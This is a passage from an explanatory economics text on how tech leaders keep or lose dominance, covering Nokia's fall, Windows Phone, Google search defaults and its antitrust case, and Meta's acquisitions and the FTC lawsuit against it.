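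Nokia's operating system, Symbian, still had far more users than either rival in 2009, but those users were worth less to developers than their number suggests. Nokia adapted Symbian separately for many of its models. The variety of models helped it sell handsets but made it harder to attract apps, because an app that worked on one phone might fail on another. People bought 81 million Symbian phones and 25 million iPhones that year. If a developer had needed ten versions of an app to cover all the Symbian phones, each version would have reached only about 8 million phones.

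Nokia's ties with the network operators, which sold many of its phones, also became a problem because the operators wanted to run their own online stores. A former Nokia executive told Lamberg and colleagues that operators' chief executives had warned Nokia not to make a phone with an app store. Nokia did open an app store, and by March 2012 it had more than 100,000 apps, but Apple's and Google's stores each had several times as many.

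BlackBerry had its own network effect from a popular messaging service that for years worked only between BlackBerry phones. WhatsApp and similar apps then let people exchange messages across different phones. A BlackBerry user could switch to an iPhone and still message friends who used a BlackBerry, so BlackBerry's service no longer tied people to its phones.

### Why Nokia could not catch up

Nokia's managers had good specifications for the iPhone about a year before its launch, and Nokia's chief executive pressed for a touch-screen phone at every executive meeting. Yet Nokia's first successful touch-screen phone, the 5800, came out in late 2008, about a year and a half late. The N97 of 2009, which Nokia had promoted as its answer to the iPhone, worked so badly that a top manager later called it a fiasco. The N8 followed in 2010, a year behind schedule.

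Vuori and Huy blame fear for Nokia's failure to compete with the iPhone. They conducted 76 interviews with managers, engineers and outside experts between November 2012 and February 2014. Top managers feared Apple, Google and the stock market, so they demanded new phones quickly. Middle managers feared the top managers, some of whom shouted and pounded tables, so they promised dates they did not believe they could meet. One described a supervisor telling staff to move the points on a chart so that progress looked better. A top manager recalled that phones that came out a year or two late had always been described as "one or two months" from completion. The software seemed nearly ready, so top managers did not order the longer repairs it needed.

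After a failure, people tend to remember the warnings and blame someone else. Vuori and Huy tried to limit this by interviewing people at different levels separately about the same events and asking for specific incidents. They also found evidence from before the collapse, including a book a former employee wrote in 2008, which described an "atmosphere of fear". So it is fairly certain that many people at Nokia were afraid and that bad news reached the top slowly. The interviews are weaker evidence that fear made Nokia lose the market. Vuori and Huy sent their findings to 331 managers, and 34 of the 37 who replied agreed, but the managers could not know what would have happened if people at Nokia had been less afraid.

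There are also reasons to doubt that fear was the main cause. The executive whose temper the interviewees mentioned most had run Nokia from 1992 to 2006, during which time it became the world's largest phone maker. Vuori and Huy note that Steve Jobs frightened Apple's managers too, but argue that he knew the technology too well for his staff to mislead him, whereas Nokia's top managers knew little about software. This is plausible, but it makes the Nokia managers' lack of software knowledge at least as important as the fear.

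Lamberg and colleagues object that fear and failure can occur together without one causing the other. They interviewed 28 former Nokia executives and industry experts and focused on the company's decisions. In their account, Nokia kept investing in Symbian for too long and gave up too soon on Maemo, a newer system that it already used in a few products. In 2010 it replaced Maemo with MeeGo, a joint project with Intel, so by early 2011 Symbian was out of date and MeeGo was not ready. Nokia also ran 40 to 50 phone projects a year, and many of the project teams wanted their own changes to Symbian. This was a conflict over shared assets, like those at IBM and Microsoft.

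Decisions leave dated records, so this account relies less on people's memories of how they felt. Even before the collapse, when Symbian still had 47 percent of the market, an analyst wrote in Gartner (2010) that it "had become uncompetitive in recent years". But Lamberg and colleagues did not have access to Nokia's archives, so their evidence for what the company chose is stronger than their evidence for why. Nobody can show that Maemo would have succeeded, either.

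### The switch to Windows Phone

Other critics blame Stephen Elop, who came from Microsoft to run Nokia in September 2010. In February 2011 he announced that Nokia would move its smartphones to Microsoft's new operating system, Windows Phone. The first of these phones went on sale late that year, so for months Nokia was selling phones with software it had publicly given up on. Its market share fell from 34 to 16 percent in 2011. The former Nokia executive Tomi Ahonen, quoted in RCR Wireless, called this "a world record in market share destruction".

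Sales figures are better evidence than interviews on this question, because analysts recorded them at the time. Nokia had already lost 15 percentage points of market share between 2007 and 2010, so the Windows decision cannot have started the decline. BlackBerry is a rough comparison for 2011, since it faced the same competitors but had not told customers it was dropping its software for another company's. It kept about two-thirds of its market share that year. If Nokia had done the same, it would have finished the year with about 23 percent. On that estimate, the switch accounts for 7 of the 18 points Nokia lost in 2011. This is a single comparison between companies with different customers, but it suggests that Elop's decision considerably sped up Nokia's decline.

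Nokia could have chosen Android, but its managers feared it would become one of many manufacturers using someone else's software. Using Android, Samsung raised its share of the smartphone market from about 3 percent in 2009 to 19 percent in 2011. The share of HTC, which had made the first Android phone, fell from 9 percent in 2011 to about 5 percent in 2012. With its factories and its brand, Nokia might have done as well as Samsung, but it would have lost control of the standard, as IBM had with the PC.

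Explanations that concern only Nokia also leave out the decline of other companies' phone software. Symbian, BlackBerry and Microsoft's phone software together fell from 85 percent of smartphone sales in 2007 to at most 6 percent in 2013. The companies behind them had different managers and customers, so the competition for apps better explains why all three declined. Nokia's mistakes help explain why it had no good replacement for Symbian when it needed one. Christensen's forecast that established phone makers would beat the iPhone was wrong about all of them.

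### Why Microsoft could not buy enough apps

Microsoft had plenty of money and the support of Nokia, one of the world's largest phone makers. Fortune's *Windows Phone surpasses BlackBerry for third place in smartphone shipments* (2013) reports that Windows Phone overtook BlackBerry in early 2013. Sales of phones with Microsoft's software almost doubled that year, from 17 million to 31 million. But sales of Android phones grew by 307 million, and Microsoft's share of the smartphone market was only 3.2 percent.

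Suppose an app earns $1 from one phone buyer in 500, and each version costs $100,000 to make. At 2013 sales levels, the Android version would earn about $1.5 million, the iPhone version $300,000 and the Windows version $62,000. The developer would make the first two and skip the third. Microsoft could cover the $38,000 loss, but doing so for 100,000 apps would cost $3.8 billion, and it would have to pay again for major updates. This spending would give Windows phone buyers roughly what Android phones already offered.

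Joe Belfiore, a senior Windows executive, wrote in 2017 that Microsoft had paid developers to make apps and had even written apps for them, but that most companies still thought Windows phones had too few users. Microsoft could not buy some apps at all. Google made no YouTube app for Windows Phone, and when Microsoft wrote its own in 2013, Google blocked it.

Windows Phone probably had other problems besides the shortage of apps. It arrived in late 2010, more than two years after the App Store, and could not run apps from Microsoft's older phones. Microsoft had also been behind Netscape before beating it, but in that case it could put its browser on almost every new PC. It had no comparable way to reach phone buyers. Microsoft completed its purchase of Nokia's phone business in 2014 and wrote off $7.6 billion connected with the deal the next year. By 2015, Microsoft's share of smartphone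 sales was 1.9 percent, according to the University of North Dakota's *Mobile Operating System Market Share*. Nokia itself survived as a maker of network equipment.

### Two systems since 2013

Android and Apple's iOS made up 94 percent of smartphone sales in 2013 and nearly all of them within a few years. Android outsold iOS five to one, but the market did not tip completely to Android because iOS still had enough users to repay developers, and those users tended to spend more on apps. Most people carry one phone, but developers can write for both systems, which is a form of multi-homing. Once the popular apps are on both, the larger system has little advantage in apps.

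Neither iOS nor Android had lost its position by 2026, nearly two decades after the iPhone's release. Regulators have tried to increase competition within each system rather than create a third. Since 2024, for example, European Union law has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones. Android phone makers' positions have been much less secure. LG stopped making phones in 2021, and HTC became a very small manufacturer. As with PC clones, customers can switch brands and keep most of their apps, so the app network mainly protects Google.

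The most successful new system is HarmonyOS, from the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei was one of the largest makers of Android phones until 2019, when American sanctions cut its new models off from Google's apps and store. It lost most of its phone sales abroad but did much better in China, where Google's app store does not operate and people already used Chinese apps. Early versions of HarmonyOS could run Android apps, so Huawei had several years to persuade developers to write for its own system before it released a version that could not run them.

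## Google's lead in web search

Google can give Android away because it earns most of its money elsewhere, mainly from advertisements next to search results. It has led web search since the early 2000s and has about 90 percent of the worldwide market. A search engine seems much easier to leave than a phone or an operating system, because it is free, its users have no apps to lose, and they can switch by visiting another website. Google, its competitors and economists still disagree about why the lead has lasted more than twenty years.

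### How Google overtook the first search engines

In the late 1990s people searched the web with AltaVista, Excite or Lycos, or looked through Yahoo's hand-made directory. Search engines ranked pages mainly by the words on them, so a seller could move up the list by repeating a popular word. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the Stanford students who founded Google in 1998, also used the links between pages. A link from a respected site was much harder to fake than a repeated word. Their method, PageRank, splits each page's score among the pages it links to, so a link counts for more when it comes from a page with a high score and few links. A page with a score of 10 and five links, for example, adds about 2 to the score of each page it links to. A computer repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

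The older companies also had a reason to neglect search. They were turning their sites into "portals" with news, email and shopping, and they sold advertisements on those pages. They therefore gained little from a search engine that sent visitors away quickly. In 2000 Yahoo hired Google to supply its search results. By the time Yahoo switched to its own technology in 2004, many of its users had learned to go to Google directly. Yahoo had helped a supplier become a rival, much as IBM had with Microsoft. People could try Google without giving up AltaVista, so Google had no lock-in to overcome.

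### Advertising and the price of defaults

In 1998, GoTo.com began auctioning places in its search results to advertisers. Google later improved the auction by also considering how often people clicked on each ad. Suppose one advertiser bids $1 a click and 1 percent of searchers click, while another bids 60 cents and 3 percent click. A thousand searches would earn Google $10 from the first ad and $18 from the second, so it puts the second on top. A search engine with more users also attracts more advertisers, and because they bid against each other, it tends to earn more from each search.

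Google spends much of this money to be the default search engine, the one that a browser or phone uses unless the user changes the setting. In 2021 it paid $26.3 billion for default positions, nearly four times all its other search-specific costs combined. Apple received the most, about $20 billion in 2022.

These payments resemble preemption, because the leader and its rivals can bid for the same default. Suppose a thousand searches are worth $50 to Google and $30 to a smaller rival with fewer advertisers. If the rival became the default and 70 percent of the searches still went to Google, Google would lose 300 searches worth $15, and the rival would gain 300 worth $9. Google could therefore outbid the rival and still come out ahead. But if nearly everyone would return to Google anyway, the default would be worth almost nothing to either company. Google's large payments therefore suggest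 that its managers expected to lose many searches without them, even though Google has long said that people use it because it is better.

### Paying people to use Bing

The best evidence on why people stay with Google comes from a field experiment by Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, which the economists first circulated in 2025. They recruited American desktop computer users through an online survey panel in the spring of 2024. The participants installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used, and 1,461 of them kept it for the full two months. About 96 percent normally used Google. The economists assigned these Google users at random to four groups:

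| Group | What the participants did | Bing's share of their searches a month or more later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Read unrelated instructions about bookmarks | about 1% |
| Active choice | Had to choose a default search engine | 2.5% |
| Switch bonus | Got an offer of $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then had to choose | 22% |
| Default change | Got an offer of $10 to make Bing the default for two days, with no later reminder | about 40% |

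When Google users had to choose a search engine, only 1.2 percent picked Bing. Many more switched when they were paid to. Bing's share during the two weeks was 31 percent among people offered $1, 64 percent among those offered $10 and 74 percent among those offered $25. Many people evidently had only a slight preference for Google, while others would not give it up for $25.

When the payments ended and these participants had to choose, a third of those who had switched stayed with Bing. The active choice group had faced the same decision, so the two weeks of using Bing probably explain the difference. In a later survey, 66 percent of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said they had got used to it. Habit therefore helps whichever search engine a person already uses.

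The default change group shows the effect of inattention. Two months later, those who had taken the $10 still made 46 percent of their searches on Bing. When asked why they were still using it, 38 percent said they preferred it, and 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or that switching was too much effort.

Better results explained less of Google's lead than one might expect. For some participants, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page. These participants rated Bing lower, but its market share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop is too small to distinguish from chance, though the true effect could be as large as 9 points. Google users had apparently expected Bing's normal results to be almost as bad as the reversed ones.

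Allcott and colleagues then fitted a model to these choices and simulated the American desktop market, counting only Google and Bing:

| Simulated change | Google's share |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| Everyone makes an active choice, with their current beliefs about Bing | 89.1% |
| Everyone knows how good Bing is, but inattention and switching costs remain | 79.7% |
| Everyone makes an active choice and knows how good Bing is | 75.8% |
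| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.1% |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users of Google's Chrome browser must choose | 74.1% |

Google's share would fall from 89% to about 76% if everyone were attentive and well informed. Wrong beliefs about Bing alone account for about 9 points of that drop. Inattention and switching costs alone account for none of it, because they also keep some people on Bing who would rather use Google. The other 4 points come from these factors combined, mostly from people who would prefer Bing if they knew it better but would never get around to changing their search engine setting.

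Most people who use Google by default would choose it anyway, but the default keeps them from finding out whether they like something else. In the simulation, making Bing the default everywhere cuts Google's share sharply, which helps explain why Google pays to be the default. It also leaves users worse off by about $73 a year each, because many inattentive people are stuck with a search engine they like much less. Letting people try Bing for two weeks and then choose would avoid most of that harm.

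An important limitation of these estimates is that they take the quality of both search engines in 2024 as given. If Google's default contracts deprived Bing of users and investment for a decade, part of the preference for Google would be a result of those contracts, and a two-month experiment could not detect that. The experiment also excluded phones, where changing the default may be harder, and its participants, who take online surveys for money, may be unusually willing to switch for $10.

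### The value of more queries

Search engines use data from their users to improve their results. If most people who search for a phrase skip the top result and click on the third, the search engine can move the third one up. Rivals with fewer users improve more slowly, so Google's opponents regard its volume of queries as a barrier to entry. Google replies that extra data soon stops improving the results.

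Allcott and colleagues tested this with Microsoft's records of Bing searches. For a year, they tracked how often people clicked on the top result for 43,991 phrases that nobody had entered in the previous year. They used only the changes in clicking that they could attribute to a new top result, because people who search for a news event in its first hour may differ from those who search a month later.

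Each doubling of past searches for a phrase raised the click rate by about half a percentage point, so going from 100 searches to 200 helped roughly as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. Each extra search added less than the one before, but more searches still raised the click rate even after thousands. Rare phrases have the most to gain, and 38.7 percent of Bing's searches are for phrases that people enter fewer than 100 times a year.

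If Bing had all of Google's data, its click rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. Two earlier studies point to similar gains. One found an improvement of about 2 percentage points as the number of searches rose from 300 to 1,900, compared with the 1.5 points implied by the new estimates. The other found an improvement of 3 to 5 points as searches rose from one to 5,000, compared with 6.1.

When the economists added data sharing to their simulation, Google's share stayed at 88.9 percent. Few people would notice Bing's small improvement, and the experiment suggested that those who did would barely respond. The economists consider this part more speculative than the rest, since it assumes that what holds for new search phrases also holds for familiar ones.

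Bing is also a poor proxy for a newcomer because it already handles a great many searches. Extrapolating the same formula to a search engine with a thousandth of Bing's volume gives a click rate of about 19 percent. A shortage of query data could therefore be a serious problem for a start-up even if it is a minor one for Microsoft.

### The antitrust case

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements next to search results. He accepted that Google had built the best search engine, but found that its exclusive default contracts had kept rivals from getting the queries they needed and discouraged investment in competitors.

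The government then asked the judge to make Google sell Chrome and possibly Android. He refused in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* of September 2, 2025, because Google had not used either product to impose the illegal restrictions. He also declined to ban payments for default positions, since losing the money would badly hurt some of the browser and phone companies that receive it. But he said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover, according to Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*.

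The judge barred Google for six years from making exclusive contracts for its search engine, Chrome and its AI assistants. Google may still pay to be the default, but it cannot require a commitment of more than a year in return. It must also give qualified competitors some of its search index and data on how users respond to results, and sell them search results and advertisements while they build their own systems.

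The judge rejected compulsory choice screens for lack of evidence that they increase competition, which fits the experiment's results. His order to share data is harder to reconcile with those results. If the estimates are right, the data will help Bing very little, and the main beneficiaries would have to be smaller search engines or companies that the experiment did not cover.

Some of those companies make AI assistants. The judge wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". No witness at the first trial had described it as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing put it at the center of his testimony. Fortune (2025) reports that venture capitalists had treated search as a "no fly zone" early in the case. By 2025 they were putting enormous sums into AI products that could compete with it. The judge thought courts should be humble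 about predicting such a market, and he noted that Google still had no serious rival in search itself.

The judge was also worried that Google would use its position in search to dominate AI assistants, so he applied the ban on exclusive contracts to both search and AI assistants rather than leaving the problem to the new competitors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of December 5, which explains the final judgment, names OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, alongside Microsoft and the search engine DuckDuckGo as companies that should easily keep their status as qualified competitors. Others must show every year that they still plan to compete.

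Both sides appealed. In its opening brief, Google accused the government of punishing a successful competitor, Perlman reported in May (2026, *Google Urges DC Circ. To Nix DOJ's Search Win*). Mediafax's *Google contestă hotărârea unei instanțe din SUA privind monopolul în domeniul căutărilor* reports that Google also argued that phone and browser makers had always been free to promote other search engines, and adds that a win for Google would cancel the order to share data. In July the Justice Department and the states asked the appeals court to uphold the ruling and consider banning default payments after all (Perlman, 2026, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*). Google filed its last brief on October 19 (Koenig, 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*). Both sides had asked for oral argument to be held as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ,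 Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

### AI assistants and the share of all questions

Google could lose a great deal of business to chatbots without its reported market share falling, because the figures usually count only search engines. Someone who asks Google 90 questions a month and Bing 10 gives Google a 90 percent share. If she then asks ChatGPT half of each instead, Google still has 90 percent of her search engine use but only 45 percent of her questions.

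Even before assistants, measures of the search market depended on what counted as search. In the browsing data behind *Market or Markets?* (2024), 78.9 percent of sessions on general search engines began at Google and 14.8 percent at Bing. But participants used specialized search tools, such as those inside YouTube and Outlook, more than Bing.

Google said in March 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 14 billion a day. A study by OpenAI and academic economists counted about 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day that summer and classified roughly a quarter of them as requests for information. Google had about 96 percent of the two services' combined total if only those requests are counted, and about 84 percent if all messages are. Neither figure is exact, because many Google searches are only meant to reach a familiar website, and one question to ChatGPT can take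 several messages. ChatGPT has since grown, from about 700 million weekly users that summer to 800 million by October 2025.

It is less clear how many of the questions people ask ChatGPT would otherwise have gone to Google. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified in May 2025 that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen the previous month for the first time, and he blamed AI. Google replied that its total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices. The judge found that tens of millions of people were asking chatbots for information they used to look up with a search engine, but that chatbots were "not yet close to replacing" search engines. In December he added that chatbots and search engines each still had uses the other lacked.

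Google's revenue from search advertising rose from $198 billion in 2024 to about $225 billion in 2025, so assistants seem to have taken some questions from Google and also prompted many that nobody would have typed into a search engine. Revenue is slow to reflect lost searches, though, because a student who takes homework questions to ChatGPT but still looks for running shoes on Google costs Google very little. Nokia's smartphone sales also kept rising for three years after the iPhone came out.

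## Facebook and the buying of challengers

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, protected its lead partly by buying companies that might have overtaken it. It bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, and the American government has been trying to undo both purchases since 2020. Facebook's managers had good reason to take small rivals seriously, because Facebook had overtaken a larger social network a few years earlier.

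### How Facebook overtook MySpace

MySpace was the most popular social network in the United States in the mid-2000s, and the media company News Corporation bought MySpace's parent company for about $580 million in 2005. Facebook began at Harvard in 2004, spread from one college to the next, and opened to everyone in 2006. By 2009 it had passed MySpace in the United States, according to a 2024 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. News Corporation sold MySpace for about $35 million in 2011.

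The network effect failed to protect MySpace because people mainly want to reach their own friends. Suppose a student has 100 friends, 80 of them at her college. Once everyone at the college has joined Facebook, it is more useful to her than a network with fifty times as many members, most of them strangers. Facebook could grow one college at a time, as the independent telephone companies had grown one neighborhood at a time. Joining was also free, and a student could keep her MySpace page while she tried Facebook.

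Many of Facebook's later users had not yet settled on any network. Facebook had 112 million monthly users in the United States and Canada at the end of 2009, and 159 million in the United States alone by early 2012. MySpace's fall therefore shows that a challenger can overtake the leading social network while the market is still growing quickly, but it is weaker evidence about a network that most adults have already joined.

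### The purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp

| | Instagram | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|
| Deal | April 2012 | February 2014 |
| Price | $1 billion | about $19 billion |
| Users worldwide | 35 million | 320 million registered (April 2013) |
| Monthly users in the United States | 3.9 million | 6.9 million (April 2013) |
| Review by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | more than four months | about a month |

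Instagram had just over a dozen employees and about 2.5 percent as many American members as Facebook. But its founders had designed it for smartphones, whose cameras were improving quickly, while Facebook was struggling to adapt its desktop website to phones. WhatsApp, a messaging service, had almost every smartphone owner in Spain as a user, compared with 9 percent in the United States. The FTC later argued that Facebook feared WhatsApp would add a social network.

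In February 2012 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an internal email about buying Instagram and similar companies that "what we're really buying is time", as quoted by Dataconomy. He explained that the purchases would give Facebook a year or more to build the companies' features into its own product before another newcomer could reach the same size. In the same exchange, which a committee of the House of Representatives published in 2020, Facebook's finance chief asked whether the aim was to neutralize a potential competitor, hire talented people or improve Facebook's products. Zuckerberg answered that it was a combination of neutralizing a competitor and improving the products. Less than an hour later he wrote again that he had not meant Facebook would buy companies to prevent them from competing.

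Meta points to other messages, including one in which Zuckerberg told Instagram's co-founder that he wanted to grow Instagram as an independent brand. Facebook could have wanted both to remove a rival and to see the rival's product succeed, but the emails leave little doubt that removing a rival was part of the reason for the purchase. The emails can't show what Instagram would have become on its own. With Facebook's money, engineers and advertising system behind it, Instagram had about 3 billion monthly users by 2025.

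### Buying a rival in order to close it

The drug company Questcor had a monopoly with Acthar, a hormone treatment for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 it bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) is about purchases like this one, in which a firm buys a project to end it. The paper models the motive for such purchases and then looks for them in drug industry records.

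The model combines the replacement effect with the preemption incentive. Suppose an established firm earns 100 from its drug, and a start-up has a competing drug that would cost 40 to finish. In the model the start-up's drug may fail, but in this example it is certain to work. If the start-up finishes its drug, it will earn 60 from it, and the established firm's profit will fall to 55. If the established firm owned both drugs, it would earn 130.

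The start-up would finish the drug, because the 60 it would earn exceeds the 40 needed to finish it. If the established firm bought the start-up, it would close the project, because a second drug would add only 30 to its profit. Closing the project would keep that profit at 100 instead of 55, so the firm could pay up to 45 for a project worth 20 to the start-up. If finishing the drug cost only 25, the established firm would still buy the start-up but would complete the drug. Patients would get the new treatment, but the two drugs would not compete.

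A buyer has less reason to close a project when it already has many competitors, because much of the new drug's business would come from them. It also has less reason when its patent on the old drug is about to expire, since cheap copies will soon destroy that drug's profit anyway.

Cunningham and colleagues tested this on 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 firms began between 1989 and 2010. They found consistent results in a wider sample of 35,712 projects, which included those with no recorded activity after they began. The data track each drug even when its owner changes, so the economists could see what happened after a sale. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same condition through the same biological mechanism.

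After the sale, projects that overlapped with one of the buyer's drugs were 23.4 percent less likely to show any development in a given year than projects that did not. Before the sale, the two groups had progressed at similar rates. The difference was concentrated in markets with few competing drugs, as the model predicts. It also seemed to shrink when the buyer's patent was close to expiry, though the sample for that result is small.

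The evidence weighs against two more innocent explanations for dropping a project. The result also held for companies that had only one drug, so it doesn't seem to come just from buyers keeping the best of several. Only 22 percent of the inventors went on to work for the buyer, which suggests that buyers didn't mainly want the scientists.

About 23 percent of the purchased projects overlapped. If deliberate closures account for the 23.4 percent shortfall, then roughly 5.4 percent of all purchases (0.23 × 0.234) were killer acquisitions. The published estimate is 5.3 to 7.4 percent, or 46 to 63 purchases a year.

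The best evidence that buyers acted on purpose comes from deals near the size above which American companies must notify the competition authorities before completing a purchase. Among deals within 5 percent of that threshold, purchases of overlapping projects bunched just below it, and other purchases did not. Only 1.8 percent of the drugs in deals just below the threshold reached the market, compared with 9.1 percent just above it. A few million dollars in price would not normally make so much difference, and the economists found no significant gap around an arbitrary lower threshold. But the comparison uses only a narrow band of deals.

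Even in the drug industry, it is unclear whether these purchases do harm overall. Patients lose the drugs that buyers shelve, but the prospect of selling to a large company may persuade more people to start drug projects.

### From drugs to apps

Instagram was not a killer acquisition, because Facebook expanded it. The model helps explain why Facebook didn't close it. In the model, buyers close projects when finishing them is expensive, and they would never close one if development cost nothing. A drug in early trials may need hundreds of millions of dollars more, while Instagram already worked and had 35 million users. Closing it would also have sent those users looking for another photo app, and Facebook had no patent that would have stopped someone from making one. Instagram is closer to the example in which the buyer finishes the drug. If the purchase harmed users, it did so by ending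 the competition between Facebook and Instagram.

Large technology companies have shut down many of the products they bought. In *Mergers in the Digital Economy* (2021), Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch examined 175 companies that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2017. The buyers discontinued most of the products, but Gautier and Lamesch found only one purchase that might have been a killer acquisition. In the other cases, the buyer seemed to want the technology or the staff for its own products. Pauline Affeldt and Reinhold Kesler studied more than 50 purchases of mobile apps by the same five companies and found that about half of the apps had been discontinued.

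These counts are harder to interpret than the drug data because nobody keeps a public record of every software project, and an app's future competitors are much less obvious than a drug's. In 2011, not everyone would have seen a photo-editing app with a dozen employees as a threat to Facebook. Reporting thresholds also limited oversight. The FTC counted 616 purchases worth at least $1 million that the five companies made from 2010 to 2019 without having to report them in advance. Most were probably harmless, but the authorities had no routine chance to check.

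### Do purchases discourage new companies?

Some investors describe a "kill zone" around the large platforms, an area of business where they won't fund start-ups because the platform would copy or buy them. Their worry about a purchase seems puzzling, because a likely sale at a high price should attract investors.

In *Kill Zone* (2020), Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argued that the prospect of a dominant platform buying start-ups can discourage investment in them. A new social app depends on enthusiasts who try it early and attract everyone else. Switching takes effort, and if these enthusiasts expect the platform to buy the app and add its best features, they can wait and get the same benefits without moving. The app then gains fewer users, so it is a weaker threat, and the platform can buy it for less. Suppose a start-up with 10 million users could sell for $500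 million. If half of those users decide to wait, its investors may get much less than $250 million, because a small network is worth less to each of its users. Investors who foresee the lower price may not fund the start-up.

The three economists studied large purchases of software companies by Facebook and Google. In the three years after a purchase, venture capital investment in similar start-ups fell by more than 40 percent relative to the rest of the software industry, and the number of deals fell by more than 20 percent. But there were only about ten such purchases, and a platform may buy the leading company in a field just as investment there is peaking. Funding would then fall even if the purchase had no effect.

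Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer studied a much larger sample of almost 400 purchases by large technology companies between 2010 and 2020. They found that venture capital investment in the same field rose after a purchase, though the effect faded within several quarters. Their sample includes many small deals that nobody would have seen as removing a serious rival, so both results may be right. Buying a minor start-up probably encourages others who hope to sell, while buying the most promising challenger may discourage anyone who hoped to replace the platform, though ten purchases are too few to establish this second effect.

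### How TikTok entered

TikTok, a short-video app from the Chinese company ByteDance, arrived in the United States in 2018. By the start of 2025, more than 170 million Americans used it every month. Most American adults already used Facebook, which had a record of who their friends were, but TikTok did not need that record. An algorithm selects the videos in its main feed based on what each person watches, and most of them come from strangers, so a new user could enjoy the app without knowing anybody there. TikTok still needed people to make videos, but they could easily post the same video on several apps.

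Meta estimated that Facebook users who had TikTok spent 17 to 26 percent less time on Facebook because of it. It responded by copying TikTok's short videos, adding Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. Reels carried few advertisements at first and took time away from parts of the apps that earned more. Meta accepted the lost revenue to keep its users, so the replacement effect did not stop it. By 2025 Americans spent most of their time on Instagram watching Reels and only 7 percent of it on friends' posts.

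Meta has done far better than Nokia did against the iPhone. It could put Reels into apps that people already opened every day and sell advertisements there through its existing system. Its advertising revenue reached $161 billion in 2024. But it now shares people's time with a competitor of similar size, whereas Instagram and WhatsApp were both smaller than Facebook when it bought them.

### The case against Meta

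The FTC sued Facebook (now Meta) in December 2020. It argued that the company had a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, and had illegally maintained it by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Under the FTC's definition, Meta's only competitors were Snapchat and MeWe, a very small network. After a trial in 2025, Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta on November 18.

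The FTC sued under a statute covering a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so the judge required proof that Meta had a monopoly in 2025. He accepted that personal social networking might have been a separate market when Facebook made the purchases, or even when the FTC sued, but he did not decide whether the purchases had harmed competition.

The result depended on whether TikTok and YouTube now belonged in the same market as Facebook. Courts usually ask whether a company that controlled all the products in a proposed market could profitably raise the price by about 5 percent. Since these apps are free, the judge asked instead whether such a company could profitably make them about 5 percent worse, for example by adding advertisements. Nobody had measured that directly, so he relied on evidence of what people use instead when an app becomes less attractive or disappears.

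He gave most weight to an experiment by the economist John List, Meta's expert witness. List tracked the phones of 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, which reduced their use by about two-thirds. For each other app, he then divided its share of the freed time by its usual share of people's time. A ratio of 1 would mean that people had spread the freed time over their activities in the usual proportions. Among those who cut back on Instagram, the ratio was 2.7 for TikTok, 2.5 for YouTube, 2.4 for Facebook and 2.1 for Snapchat.

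India's 2020 ban on TikTok allowed a longer test. Nine months later, Indians were spending over 60 percent more time on Facebook and 150 percent more on Instagram. In a weighted average of other countries with similar earlier trends, time on Facebook had not changed and time on Instagram had risen by about 25 percent.

With TikTok and YouTube included, Meta had about 30 percent of the time that Americans spent in this market. With TikTok but not YouTube, it had 54 percent, down from 58 percent in 2022. Courts have rarely found a monopoly below about 65 or 70 percent, so Meta would have won even if the market had excluded YouTube.

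The FTC objected that people also switch away from monopolies. A monopolist raises its price, or lets its product get worse, until some customers start to leave, so some switching is compatible with monopoly power. This is a fair caution about switching evidence in general, but the judge did not think it was enough to prove the FTC's case. The amount of time that moved in the India figures is hard to reconcile with the idea that TikTok and Instagram serve separate needs.

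The ruling is much weaker evidence about the purchases themselves. In the Microsoft case, the appeals court was willing to protect small challengers without proof that they would have succeeded. The FTC's case against Meta failed before the court reached that question, because a new competitor had grown up between the purchases and the trial. A company could in principle buy every serious rival, face no competition for ten years and escape this kind of lawsuit once a new rival entered the market.

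The FTC announced its appeal on January 20, 2026 (Bloomberg, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026). In its opening brief in May, the agency argued that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). More than two dozen state attorneys general supported the FTC. Meta replied in August that the judge had been right to look at present competition (Koenig, *Meta Tells DC Circ. To Reject FTC Appeal*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported Meta. In October the FTC was still urging the appeals court to revive the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

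### Challengers that are not for sale

A leader can buy a challenger only if the challenger's owners think staying independent is worth less than the leader would pay to remove the threat. Suppose the leader earns 100 a year, and the challenger's owners expect to replace it and earn 120. The leader cannot offer them enough, even if it gives up its entire profit, and this is true even if the owners' forecast is wrong. Snapchat's founders turned down a reported $3 billion from Facebook in 2013, and Facebook copied some of Snapchat's features instead.

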